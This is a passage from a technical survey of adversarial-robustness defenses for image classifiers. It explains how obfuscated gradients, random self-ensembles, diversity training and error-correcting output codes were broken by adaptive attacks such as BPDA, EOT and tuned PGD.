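- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from long computations, such as an optimization loop that cleans the image before the network classifies it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so if each of 200 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than a billionth of it remains.

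The table gives each defense's accuracy under the new attacks, without any adversarial training that its inventors had added as an extra.

| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Data | Budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman et al.) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (Ma et al.) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5 |
| Input transformations (Guo et al.) | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2, scaled to image size) | 0 |
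| Activation pruning (Dhillon et al.) | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie et al.) | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0 |
| PixelDefend (Song et al.) | Exploding or vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9 |
| Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al.) | Exploding or vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2, scaled to image size) | 55 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry et al.) | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47 |
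| Cascade adversarial training (Na et al.) | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15 |

Both defenses without obfuscated gradients are forms of adversarial training. Ma and colleagues proposed their measure to study adversarial examples rather than as a defense, so its failure is less surprising than the others'.

### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Let $h$ be a preprocessing step such as rounding, and let $L(u)$ be the network's loss on the preprocessed image $u = h(x)$. By the chain rule,

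$$\nabla_x L(h(x)) = J_h(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=h(x)},$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $h$. If $h$ rounds its input, $J_h$ is zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is zero even if the network itself has a perfectly good gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces $J_h$ with the derivatives of a smooth function $s$ that roughly matches $h$:

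$$\nabla_x L(h(x)) \approx J_s(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=h(x)}.$$

Many defenses change the image only slightly, so $h(x) \approx x$. Then $s$ can be the identity function, and $J_s$ drops out of the formula. The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the network's gradient at the result, and uses it to update the original image.

Suppose a classifier rounds a single pixel value to the nearest tenth and answers "dog" if the result is above 0.43 and "cat" otherwise. The image is a cat with value 0.42, which rounds to 0.4, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. The attacker tries to increase the rounded value minus 0.43. The true gradient of this objective is zero at 0.42, so PGD doesn't move. If the attacker replaces rounding with the identity function when computing the gradient, the gradient is 1 and the attacker steps upward, say by 0.02 at a time. The first step reaches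 0.44, which still rounds to 0.4, but the second reaches 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the answer to "dog".

The attacker must keep the real rounding when computing the classifier's output. Otherwise, the attack would appear to succeed at 0.44 and stop one step too early. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the output and the gradient failed completely against PixelDefend and was much less effective against thermometer encoding.

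Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of bits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors tested it on CIFAR-10 with an attack they designed for such codes, and measured 50% accuracy under attack without adversarial training and 80% with it. BPDA, using a ramp in place of each bit's jump from 0 to 1, reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Ordinary adversarial training keeps nearly 50% at the same perturbation limit, so the adversarially trained network was less robust with the encoding than without it. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weaker attack that the inventors used to generate training examples.

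For long computations, the attacker can sometimes change variables instead. If $g$ is the cleaning loop, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $r$ with $g(r(z)) = r(z)$ for all $z$, and then searches over $z$. Every candidate image $r(z)$ passes through the loop unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through it. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, so the attacker can search directly among that network's outputs. This search always found adversarial examples, with about 46% more distortion than an undefended network required. But Defense-GAN's own search for the closest output is imperfect and shifts even images that the generator produced, so this attack failed against the actual defense. A BPDA attack on the actual defense succeeded on only 45% of images, so Defense-GAN is the partial break in the count.

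### Averaging over random choices

If a defense makes a random choice $t$ each time it classifies an image, the attacker wants a perturbation that works for most values of $t$. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore raises the expected loss:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f_t(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f_t(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f_{t_j}(x),y).$$

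Here $f_t$ is the classifier that results from the choice $t$. The first equality holds if the distribution of $t$ doesn't depend on the image. The approximation uses $k$ new draws at each step. These draws are in effect members of an ensemble that share their weights, and EOT is the averaged-gradient attack on them.

To see why one draw may not be enough, suppose each gradient has a common part of length 1 plus independent noise of length 3. In thousands of dimensions, the noise is almost perpendicular to the common part. Averaging $k$ gradients shrinks the noise to $3/\sqrt{k}$, so the cosine between the average and the common part is about

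$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+9/k}},$$

which is 0.32 for one draw, 0.73 for ten and 0.88 for thirty. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, prove that for linear classifiers the change an attacker needs grows in proportion to one over this cosine, where the cosine compares the attack direction with the best direction for the draws used in classification. In the example, the attacker must go 3.2 times as far as necessary with one draw, but only 1.1 times as far with thirty. They point out that the cosine practically never reaches 1 with a finite number of draws, so a little of the effect always remains. But the effect only makes adversarial examples harder to find, and the nearest one is no farther away than before.

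### Random crops, random resizing and random pruning

Three of the defeated defenses are the closest to ensembles because they sample many versions of the input or the network. Guo and colleagues tested five input transformations on ImageNet: random cropping, reducing the number of pixel levels, JPEG compression, restoring randomly deleted pixels, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. The best ones kept over 60% accuracy in their tests. They believed it was crucial that the attacker didn't know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping, BPDA against JPEG compression and reduced pixel levels, and both methods against pixel restoration and patch rebuilding. Accuracy fell to 0% even at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and the network put every image in the class the attacker had chosen.

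Xie and colleagues enlarge the image to a random size and pad it with zeros at a random position. This technique had earned second place in the 2017 contest. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, there are 32 possible sizes and 12,528 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack Xie and colleagues tried used a small fixed set of combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible".

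Their attack had overfitted to its fixed set, much as transfer attacks overfit to a single surrogate. EOT, which draws new combinations at every step, reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Dhillon and colleagues' stochastic activation pruning adds randomness inside the network. It sets some of each layer's activations to zero, with probabilities that depend on their size, and scales up the rest. They had tested it only against a single gradient step based on one random draw. Averaging ten draws per step reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. The attackers also had to fix a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode. The EOT equality doesn't strictly hold here, because the pruning probabilities depend on the image, but the averaged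 gradients were good enough for the attack to work.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, later asked whether these attacks had needed EOT at all. They reran them with a single draw per step and, where necessary, a smaller step size:

| Defense | Gradients per image with EOT | Gradients per image without EOT | Success without EOT (%) |
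|---|---|---|---|
| Guo et al. | 30,000 | 1,000 | 99 |
| Xie et al. | 30,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Dhillon et al. | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |

An iterated attack that makes a new random draw at each step already averages over many draws by the time it finishes. The original evaluations of the three defenses therefore failed because nobody had run an ordinary attack for long enough against the real, randomized system, not because they lacked EOT. EOT did help against stronger randomness. With heavy Gaussian noise on ImageNet, 100 steps of ten draws each produced the target class on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw each.

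Gao and colleagues also show in a toy model that a majority vote over a randomized defense's answers recovers the undefended classifier. Inputs $x$ are scattered around $+1$ for one class and around $-1$ for the other, and the undefended classifier outputs the sign of $x$. The defense adds noise $\theta$ with mean 1. After retraining, the classifier subtracts that mean, so it outputs the sign of $x + \theta - 1$. The noise can make any single answer wrong, but $\theta - 1$ is positive as often as negative, so a majority vote over many draws gives the sign of $x$.

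The toy classifier is linear, but when a decision boundary is curved, averaging over noise changes the classifier and can make it more robust. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) bounds how much accuracy networks with injected noise can lose under any attack, including EOT.

### Random Self-Ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, made the link between noise and ensembles explicit. Storing a hundred copies of AlexNet would take 24 gigabytes, so they turned one network into many by adding fresh Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer. They kept the noise on during training and classification, and averaged the output probabilities over several noisy passes. Accuracy stopped improving after about ten passes, though they used 50 in their main tests. They intended the noise both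 to make the classifier more stable and to "fool gradient-based attacks".

Training one noisy version at a time also trains the ensemble, because

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[-\log p_y(x,\epsilon)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[p_y(x,\epsilon)\big],$$

where $p_y(x,\epsilon)$ is the probability of the true class under noise $\epsilon$. The left side is the average loss of the noisy versions, and the right side is the loss of their averaged prediction. Lowering the left side pushes down a ceiling on the right. The same inequality is less convenient for an attacker, since raising the average loss does not guarantee a higher ensemble loss.

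Liu and colleagues also argued that the noise limits how steeply the loss can change with the input. This argument is weaker because they treated the loss as convex and used a measure of its curvature as a measure of its slope.

"Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-Ensemble" tested its defense with a Carlini-Wagner attack that took the noise into account. On CIFAR-10, with the attack's constant $c$ at 0.03, Random Self-Ensemble kept 86% accuracy, compared with 48% for the best rival in the paper's table and 9% for an undefended network. Raising $c$ to 0.2 reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 35%. PGD-based adversarial training did only slightly better in the paper's comparison and took about ten times as long to train. When the attack was strong enough, a single noisy pass was more accurate than the average of 50. The paper suggests that most of the noisy versions were wrong by then,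 in which case voting lowers accuracy.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2021), in *GradDiv*, retested Random Self-Ensemble on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It classified 84.3% of clean images correctly, but only 19.3% of images correctly under every attack they tried, compared with 35.4% for an adversarially trained network. Oddly, PGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 22.7% when it used one new noise draw per step, but only to 39.7% when it averaged the gradient over ten. A more precise gradient shouldn't make an attack weaker, so at least the second attack probably had poor settings, and the ensemble's true accuracy under attack may well be below 19.3%.

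Two of the inventors of Random Self-Ensemble had meanwhile proposed a successor, *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018). It made the network's weights random instead of adding noise to its layers, and combined this with adversarial training. To test it, they used an attack with one random draw of the weights per step, expecting the noise to cancel out over many steps. On STL-10, a collection of 96-by-96-pixel photographs, the network kept 37.6% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.035, compared with 27.4% for adversarial training alone.

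Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, reproduced the 37.6% accuracy, then lowered it to 30.3% by averaging gradients over several draws of the weights at each step. The random-weight network then had no advantage over an adversarially trained network without random weights, which reached 30.6% after some tuning. At a budget of 0.07, averaging lowered the random-weight network's accuracy from 21.1% to 8.6%, below the other network's 10.8%. Implicit averaging over 150 steps was clearly not enough in this case. The question is not fully settled, because Lee and colleagues later measured 43.0% for the same method on CIFAR-10, more than for adversarial training.

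### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five observations that suggest obfuscated or masked gradients. In each case the attack is doing worse than it should.

1. A single-step attack beats an iterated one. The iterated attack has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can use every black-box attack too. Transferred examples cut the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, while its inventors' white-box attack left 80%.
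3. An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with a picture of something else. The inventors of Defense-GAN ran an attack with no limit on ℓ2 distance, and it fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Trying 100,000 random points within the budget is a crude method that a useful gradient should easily outdo.
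5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. It permits every change that the smaller budget permits, and more.

The 2017 tables for averaged ensembles also fit the first sign, though the budgets there were unequal.

If a defense shows any of these signs, its measured robust accuracy is probably too high. The absence of the signs proves little, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defense adds noise of a learned strength to a network's weights or activations, and it showed none of the five signs in its inventors' tests.

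Popovic and colleagues trained networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, PGD left the plain network with 50.9% accuracy and the standard noisy version with 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 draws per step, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. The noise also raised accuracy on clean images from 78.1% to 82.0%, which may be part of the reason. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but caution that even this may not catch every case.

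The outcome of the checklist also depends on which attacks a researcher compares. Lee and colleagues report that their defense, which trains a random-weight network so that the gradients of different draws point in different directions, shows none of the signs of obfuscated gradients. With a single fixed draw, however, FGSM left it with 71.3% accuracy and PGD with 75.7%. The one-step attack was therefore stronger than the iterative one, which is the first sign. With ten draws per step, PGD was stronger, leaving 45.9% accuracy to FGSM's 63.3%. Researchers were still using the checklist in 2024. *RSC-SNN*, which proposes a randomized defense for spiking neural networks, marks all five items "Pass" in a table, but EOT lowered the accuracy of its more robust CIFAR-10 version from 58.9% under PGD to 48.9%.

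### How an ensemble can mask gradients

Athalye and colleagues did not test an ordinary averaged ensemble. They mention ensembles of defenses only in passing, citing the 2017 attacks on combined defenses to support the view that such ensembles are usually not much stronger than their best component. Averaging does not itself obfuscate gradients, because the average of several smooth networks is also smooth and backpropagation gives its exact gradient. When an averaged ensemble resists PGD without being robust, something other than the averaging must be interfering with the attack.

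| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few or too small steps | Eight steps that only just add up to the budget | More steps, random restarts |
| Unstable arithmetic | Saturated softmax outputs, division by nearly zero | A loss based on logits, a corrected formula |
| Non-differentiable parts | Majority voting, rounding | BPDA |
| Randomness | Noise layers, or drawing one whole member per image | EOT |
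| Conflicting members | Gradients that largely cancel | Reweighting members, dropping those already fooled |

Conflict between members is the hardest of these to judge because it could also make the ensemble genuinely robust. Lee and colleagues show that a small step of length $\alpha$ in direction $g$ raises the expected loss by about $\alpha\, \bar g^\top g$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. The best step follows $\bar g$ and raises the loss by about $\alpha \|\bar g\|$. If the members' gradients largely cancel, $\bar g$ is short and even the best step raises the loss only a little.

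*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) argues that in an idealized network with random weights, the gradients cancel completely, which makes the network "provably immune to gradient-based adversarial attacks". If the average gradient were zero at every point within the perturbation budget, the expected loss would be constant there and no attack of any kind could raise it. A zero gradient at only the original image doesn't give this protection, because the loss may rise steeply a short distance away.

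## Three ensemble defenses broken in 2020

Three ensemble defenses appeared at leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and all claimed white-box robustness without using randomness. One trains its members to favor different wrong classes. Another uses each output to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the third combines members that compute at different numerical precisions. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry thought these looked like the strongest ensembles available, but they broke all three, along with ten other defenses, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

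### From hypothesis to attack

Athalye and colleagues had needed new techniques such as BPDA to break the defenses of 2018. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues found that existing tools were enough and that the trouble lay in how people used them. They followed the same procedure for each defense:

1. Read the paper and the code, and form hypotheses about why the original attack might have failed.
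2. Test the hypotheses in small experiments.
3. Write the simplest loss that matches what the defense computes, and choose a method to optimize it.
4. Use whatever the attack reveals to improve it, and repeat.

They reported their failed attempts as well as the final attacks, because earlier papers had mostly shown only the attack that worked. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defenses' inventors had tried.

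They also wanted the loss to be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always makes for a stronger attack. One of the thirteen defenses had been tested with an inconsistent loss. It has a separate detector for each class, and only the detector for the predicted class checks the image. Its inventors tried to fool the classifier and every detector at once, so much of the optimization went toward detectors that would never check the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked one target class at a time, with only that class's detector in the loss, and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

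Another of the thirteen defenses works much like an ensemble. It blends the input image with each of 15 other images and averages the logits for the blends. Its inventors attacked it by averaging several perturbations, each from a separate attack, and measured about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted the whole blending procedure at every step of their attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without blending.

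The teams behind twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results, and the other team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown the underlying ideas to work, not that the ideas were worthless. They also warned against reusing their attacks as a standard test, since for any fixed attack someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, one such fixed attack, only partially succeeded against two of the defenses they had broken completely.

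### Diversity among the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. They reasoned that separately trained networks give similar outputs, which helps adversarial examples transfer between them. Making the ensemble's members disagree about the true class would lower accuracy, so ADP makes them disagree only about the wrong classes.

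An averaged prediction can benefit from this kind of disagreement. Suppose an attack on a cat photograph makes each of three members assign a probability of 0.4 to cat and 0.6 to a different wrong class. Every member is wrong, but the average is still right, with 0.4 for cat and 0.2 for each of the three wrong classes. If all three members had assigned 0.6 to dog, the average would be wrong too.

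To measure the disagreement, take each member's probabilities, delete the entry for the true class, and rescale the rest into a vector $\tilde p^{(m)}$ of length 1. The ensemble diversity is the squared volume that the members' vectors span, which is a determinant:

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det G, \qquad G_{mn} = \tilde p^{(m)\top}\,\tilde p^{(n)}.$$

For two members, this equals 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors. In the table, the photograph shows a cat, and the three numbers for each member are its probabilities for cat, dog and ship.

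| Member 1 | Member 2 | ED |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 1 |

Both members give cat the same probability in every row, so the diversity does not reduce accuracy. The volume is always zero when there are more members than wrong classes, so the measure works for at most nine members on CIFAR-10.

All the members train together, and the loss for one image is

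$$-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p^{(m)}_y(x)\;-\;\Big[\alpha\,H(\bar p)+\beta\,\log \mathrm{ED}\Big], \qquad H(\bar p)=-\sum_{k}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k.$$

The part in square brackets is the ADP regularizer. Its first term, the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction, is larger when the probability is spread over more classes. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term is useless without the entropy term. ED depends only on the directions of the vectors, so it can be high even if the probabilities of the wrong classes shrink to zero. The entropy term keeps those probabilities from vanishing.

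They also derived the ideal solution. For three members, ten classes and their $\alpha = 2$, the formula gives the true class a probability of about 0.59. Each member then divides the remaining 0.41 equally among three wrong classes, and no two members share a wrong class. The division can differ between images, so they call the method adaptive.

However, the regularizer acts only on the training images. An attacker can look for a nearby image on which all the members favor the same wrong class, and the training loss does not directly prevent such an image from existing.

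### What the ADP tests measured

Pang and colleagues compared ensembles of three small residual networks trained with and without the regularizer. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ADP ensemble had a slightly lower error rate than the ordinary one (6.56% versus 6.78%), although its individual members made slightly more errors. The table shows accuracy in percent under white-box attacks.

| Attack | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
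|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 36.5 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| BIM | 0.01 | 18.5 | 44.0 | 46.6 |
| BIM | 0.02 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 23.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 30.4 |

Most of the apparent gain came from the entropy term. Under PGD at a budget of 0.01, the entropy term alone added 20 percentage points and the diversity term another 5. These figures do not fully separate the effects of entropy and diversity, because training with the entropy term alone also made the members much more diverse.

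Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training loss that should mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. But some figures looked odd. BIM was more effective than PGD at the smaller budget, although PGD's random start usually helps.

The step size probably explains this. Both attacks took ten steps of one tenth of the budget, so the steps added up to exactly the budget, as in the BIM attack that Strauss and colleagues ran on their ensembles. This limits PGD more than BIM, because a pixel value whose random start is below the original can't reach the upper edge of the budget. But PGD was slightly stronger at the larger CIFAR-10 budget and much stronger on MNIST.

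The other suspicious result was a comparison with adversarial training at a budget of 0.02. ADP had 30.4% accuracy and an adversarially trained ensemble had 27.8%, which Tramèr and colleagues considered fairly unlikely for a method that never trains on adversarial examples. These two numbers come from different attacks. Under PGD, the adversarially trained ensemble had 32.8% and ADP had 30.4%, while under BIM, the ensemble had 27.8% and ADP had 31.0%. The ensemble was also weak for an adversarially trained model, since the network of Mądry and colleagues had kept 45.8% accuracy at a larger budget of 0.031. Matching the ensemble was therefore less surprising than it seemed, but the suspicion about ADP turned out to be right.

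The attack on ADP used the released networks and a perturbation budget of 0.01, which is about 2.5 pixel levels out of 255 and a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Each row of the table adds one change to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the original test | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three random starts per image | 7 |
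| Brendel-Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| Repeats of that attack | 0 |

The larger steps took no extra computation and removed almost half of the apparent robustness. The Brendel-Bethge attack works in the opposite direction from PGD, starting at a heavily perturbed image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moving along the decision boundary toward the original. This attack didn't exist when Pang and colleagues published their method, but they would have found an accuracy of 7% if they had run PGD with better settings.

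Nothing in this attack is specific to ADP. *DVERGE* (2020), which introduces a later method for diversifying ensemble members, reports a similar result from its own test of ADP. Accuracy with three members was 9.3% at a budget of 0.01 and 0.4% at 0.02. *DVERGE* also found some evidence of gradient masking. With eight members and a budget of 0.02, white-box attacks left 4.9% accuracy, while transferred examples left only 0.4%, and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a standard warning sign. Any masking had a small effect compared with how much short steps distorted the original test.

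ADP was designed to reduce transfer, so it might still have been useful against attackers who can't see the model. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested this in *Beware the Black-Box* with an attacker who has some or all of the training images, labels them by querying the defense, and trains a surrogate on those labels.

On CIFAR-10, ADP did slightly worse against these attacks than an undefended network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale clothing images in ten classes, it did about as well as the undefended one. Mahmood and colleagues could not explain the CIFAR-10 result, because ADP's accuracy on clean images was slightly higher. Perhaps the differences between members matter little when the surrogate has learned to imitate the whole ensemble. Adversarial examples transferred less often between ADP's own members, but this did not protect the ensemble from examples made with an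 outside surrogate.

### Error-correcting output codes

Output codes give each member of an ensemble a different task, whereas ADP's members all learn the same task and differ only in their mistakes. Dietterich and Bakiri proposed output codes in the 1990s to build a classifier for many classes out of yes-or-no classifiers. Verma and Swami (2019) used them to defend against adversarial examples in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*.

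Each class gets a codeword, a string of bits, and each member learns to predict one bit. The following code has four classes and six bits:

| Class | Cat? | Dog? | Ship? | Cat or dog? | Cat or ship? | Cat or truck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To classify an image, the ensemble collects the six predicted bits and picks the class whose codeword differs from them in the fewest places, a count called the Hamming distance. For a cat photograph, the members should output 100111. If an attack flips the fourth bit, the output 100011 is one bit from cat and two from truck, so the ensemble still answers cat. If the attack also flips the first bit, the output 000011 is two bits from cat and one from truck, so the ensemble answers truck.

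A code in which any two codewords differ in at least $d$ bits can correct $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits. Here $d = 3$, so the code can correct one wrong bit. An ordinary classifier with one output per class corresponds to the codewords 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Any two of these differ in two bits, so this code cannot correct any.

Verma and Swami used Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half of their bits. With 32 bits, $d$ is 16 and the code corrects seven errors, whereas a majority vote among 32 ordinary members would tolerate 15. Longer codes don't change the proportion much. By Plotkin's bound, $d$ can't exceed about 56% of the code length when there are ten classes, so no code can guarantee to correct more than about 28% of its bits.

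The case for output codes therefore depends on the members making different mistakes. A perturbation that makes a cat look less like an animal may not affect a member that separates cats and ships from everything else. If the members' errors are unrelated enough, an attacker will struggle to flip even a quarter of the bits at once. Verma and Swami recognized this, but they used only four separate networks to produce the bits. In the 32-bit version, the eight outputs of each network shared most of its layers.

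They also used a softer version of the nearest-codeword rule. With the bits written as $-1$ and $+1$, let $c_k$ be the codeword of class $k$ and $z(x)$ the vector of raw outputs. The probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\max\big(c_k^\top \tanh(z(x)),\,0\big)}{\sum_j \max\big(c_j^\top \tanh(z(x)),\,0\big)}.$$

Tanh maps each output to between $-1$ and $1$. If all the outputs are close to $-1$ or $1$, the product $c_k^\top \tanh(z)$ equals the number of bits minus twice the Hamming distance. In the example with one flipped bit, the products are 4 for cat, 2 for truck, 0 for ship and $-4$ for dog, so the probabilities are 0.67 for cat and 0.33 for truck. Verma and Swami expected adversarial examples to get such uncertain predictions more often than under softmax, which is confident almost everywhere.

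Their CIFAR-10 results were impressive. All the figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Clean images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.4 | 7.0 |
| 16-bit code, one network | 86.6 | 9.9 |
| 16-bit code, four networks | 88.8 | 51.5 |
| 32-bit code, four networks | 89.1 | 57.4 |
| 64-bit code, four networks | 89.6 | 60.1 |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.1 | 47.0 |

The code alone added almost nothing, but dividing the bits among four networks seemed to add more than 40 percentage points. The ensembles also beat adversarial training on both measures, with far fewer weights and no adversarial examples during training. NeurIPS (2019) described the results as very promising in its decision on the paper.

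### An impossible accuracy

Tramèr and colleagues found the first sign that the attack used to test the defense was too weak in a graph of accuracy against perturbation budget. The defense still had nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every test image into the same grey square, which limits true robust accuracy to about 10% when there are ten classes. The attack had therefore missed adversarial examples that can be made without gradients.

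The 40% must come from the MNIST graph, because the CIFAR-10 graph stops at 0.3. Verma and Swami had themselves mentioned the grey square to explain why accuracy fell sharply around 0.5. They took the fall as evidence that their method did not mask gradients, but that argument required accuracy to be down to chance by 0.5, and it wasn't.

Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code, which applied several operations in a row after the networks' raw outputs:

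1. A sigmoid function, of which tanh is a rescaled version, squeezed each raw output into a fixed range.
2. The code computed the class scores and took their logarithm.
3. A softmax function turned the logarithms back into probabilities.
4. The cross-entropy loss took the logarithm again.

The gradient can vanish at the first step, the tanh. If a raw output is 10, its tanh differs from 1 by about four billionths, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The computer then evaluates the derivative, $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, as 0, and backpropagation passes no gradient to that bit's network. This may happen for many bits when the ensemble is confident.

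The next two steps, the logarithm and the softmax, make the problem worse. They cancel out mathematically because softmax begins by exponentiating its inputs, but on a computer they can lose precision, and the logarithm of a score close to zero is a very large negative number. None of these steps changes the predicted class, so a defender may never notice a problem.

The remedy was to skip them. The attackers scored each class directly from the raw outputs,

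$$s_k(x) = c_k^\top z(x),$$

and used these scores as logits in the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the true class with its strongest rival. This lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20% at a budget of 0.031.

The final attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each. It also counted an image as broken if any of PGD's 100 steps produced an adversarial example, even if a later step lost it. Accuracy then fell below 5%. Running PGD 45 times per image takes a lot of compute, but the attack used no techniques that were new in 2020.

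Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, reached a similar conclusion with a different attack. They chose a target class and pushed the raw outputs toward its codeword, at each step targeting the bit that agreed with it least. They also gave every bit its own network, which should have made the defense stronger. With enough iterations, the attack produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images. The average distortion they report corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 3.1 levels out of 255, roughly 20% more than the 2.6 for an ordinary network. The code also slowed the search. With the settings that required the least computation, the attack succeeded on 69% of images, while a Carlini-Wagner attack on the ordinary network succeeded on 93%.

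Output codes did no better than ADP when the attacker couldn't see the model. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, the coded ensemble did worse than an undefended network on CIFAR-10, except against an attacker with only 1% of the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, it did about 7 percentage points better than the undefended network on average.

### Do fully separate members help?

Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, suspected that the shared layers had been the weak point. Gagné had earlier helped design the specialists+1 ensemble. They trained 16-bit codes on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of sharing and attacked them at a budget of 0.031. They chose a decoding rule that avoids the unstable operations, and ran some attacks with the tanh removed. The last column of the table gives the accuracy under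 the most damaging of their ℓ∞ attacks.

| Ensemble | Clean images (%) | Strongest ℓ∞ attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks, averaged | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| 16 bits, four per network | 88.5 | 1.4 |
| 16 bits, two per network | 87.5 | 7.1 |
| 16 bits, one per network | 85.8 | 26.4 |

The trend supports their suspicion and suggests that giving members different tasks makes them harder to fool at the same time. The comparison with 16 ordinary networks is especially useful because it holds the number of networks constant.

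The 26.4% may still be much too high. Ordinary PGD left the fully separate ensemble with 41.1%, and the figure fell to 26.4% only because the researchers kept successful examples that PGD had found and then lost. Since PGD kept losing them, it had probably not settled on a good solution. Philippon and Gagné did not report targeting each wrong class in turn or restarting several times, which had helped bring the original defense from just under 20% to under 5%. Zhang and colleagues, who also used one network per bit, succeeded on nearly every image, but they did not limit the size of the changes.

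Other researchers have continued to build on the idea. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) trains the members jointly to be more diverse and reports up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's method. That method's accuracy under attack proved to be close to zero, so the margin is weak evidence of security. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) instead learns the codewords.

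### Members with mixed precision

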